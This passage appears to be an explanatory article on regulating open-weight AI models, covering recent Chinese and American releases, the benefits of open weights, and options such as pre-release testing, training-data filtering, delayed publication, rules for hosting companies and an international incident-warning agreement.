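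The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and a month later the model ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. American companies release weights too. The Rundown AI reported that Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

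Even companies that wanted to obey a recall would need time. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that removing Chinese models from American businesses would take years, The Record reported. The chairs named Airbnb and DoorDash among the businesses using such models.

### The case for open release

Open weights have benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings and repeat one another's tests without the developer's permission. Neither a company nor a government can suddenly switch off a downloaded model, which matters more after the Fable shutdown. The model stays the same until its user changes it, so a test from last year still applies, much as a drug trial still applies to an unchanged pill.

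Supporters add that regulators should count only the *extra* danger from a new release. If similar models are already available, or a Chinese company will publish one next month, banning an American release prevents little harm and loses these benefits. This argument is persuasive for a model less capable than those people can already download, but much weaker for the first open-weight model that can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, because every later release would then seem to add little danger.

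### What could replace a recall?

The main protection has to come before release. Testers should examine an open-weight model with its safeguards removed and after further training in dangerous skills, because some users will do both. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot did this for cyberattacks, and The Next Web reported that Kimi's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. That is a small reduction, and the lower score is still far above the previous model's 33%. Filtering may work better for biology. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that small models trained without dangerous biology material resisted extensive attempts to teach it to them later, though they could still use it when it was supplied in a prompt.

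A developer could also host a model for several months before publishing its weights. This would reveal common failures while the developer could still correct them, and would give defenders time to fix weaknesses the model could find. It would reveal less about how people would use the model after removing its safeguards.

After release, governments could require companies that run open-weight models for others to keep logs, report incidents and stop offering a dangerous model. SB 53 does not require them to report, because it covers only those who train frontier models. Most people would have to rent computers to use a trillion-parameter model at full speed, because it takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed, while a top consumer graphics card holds about 32. Regulating hosting companies would therefore stop casual misuse, but not misuse by a foreign government or criminal group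 with its own servers. It also would not cover smaller models that run on a laptop.

Only an international agreement could deal with weights that a company publishes from another country. The United States and China would have to agree on which abilities are too dangerous to release openly and how to test for them. That would be difficult, because open releases win users abroad and each country would suspect the other of cheating. An agreement to warn each other about serious incidents would be an easier start. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents.
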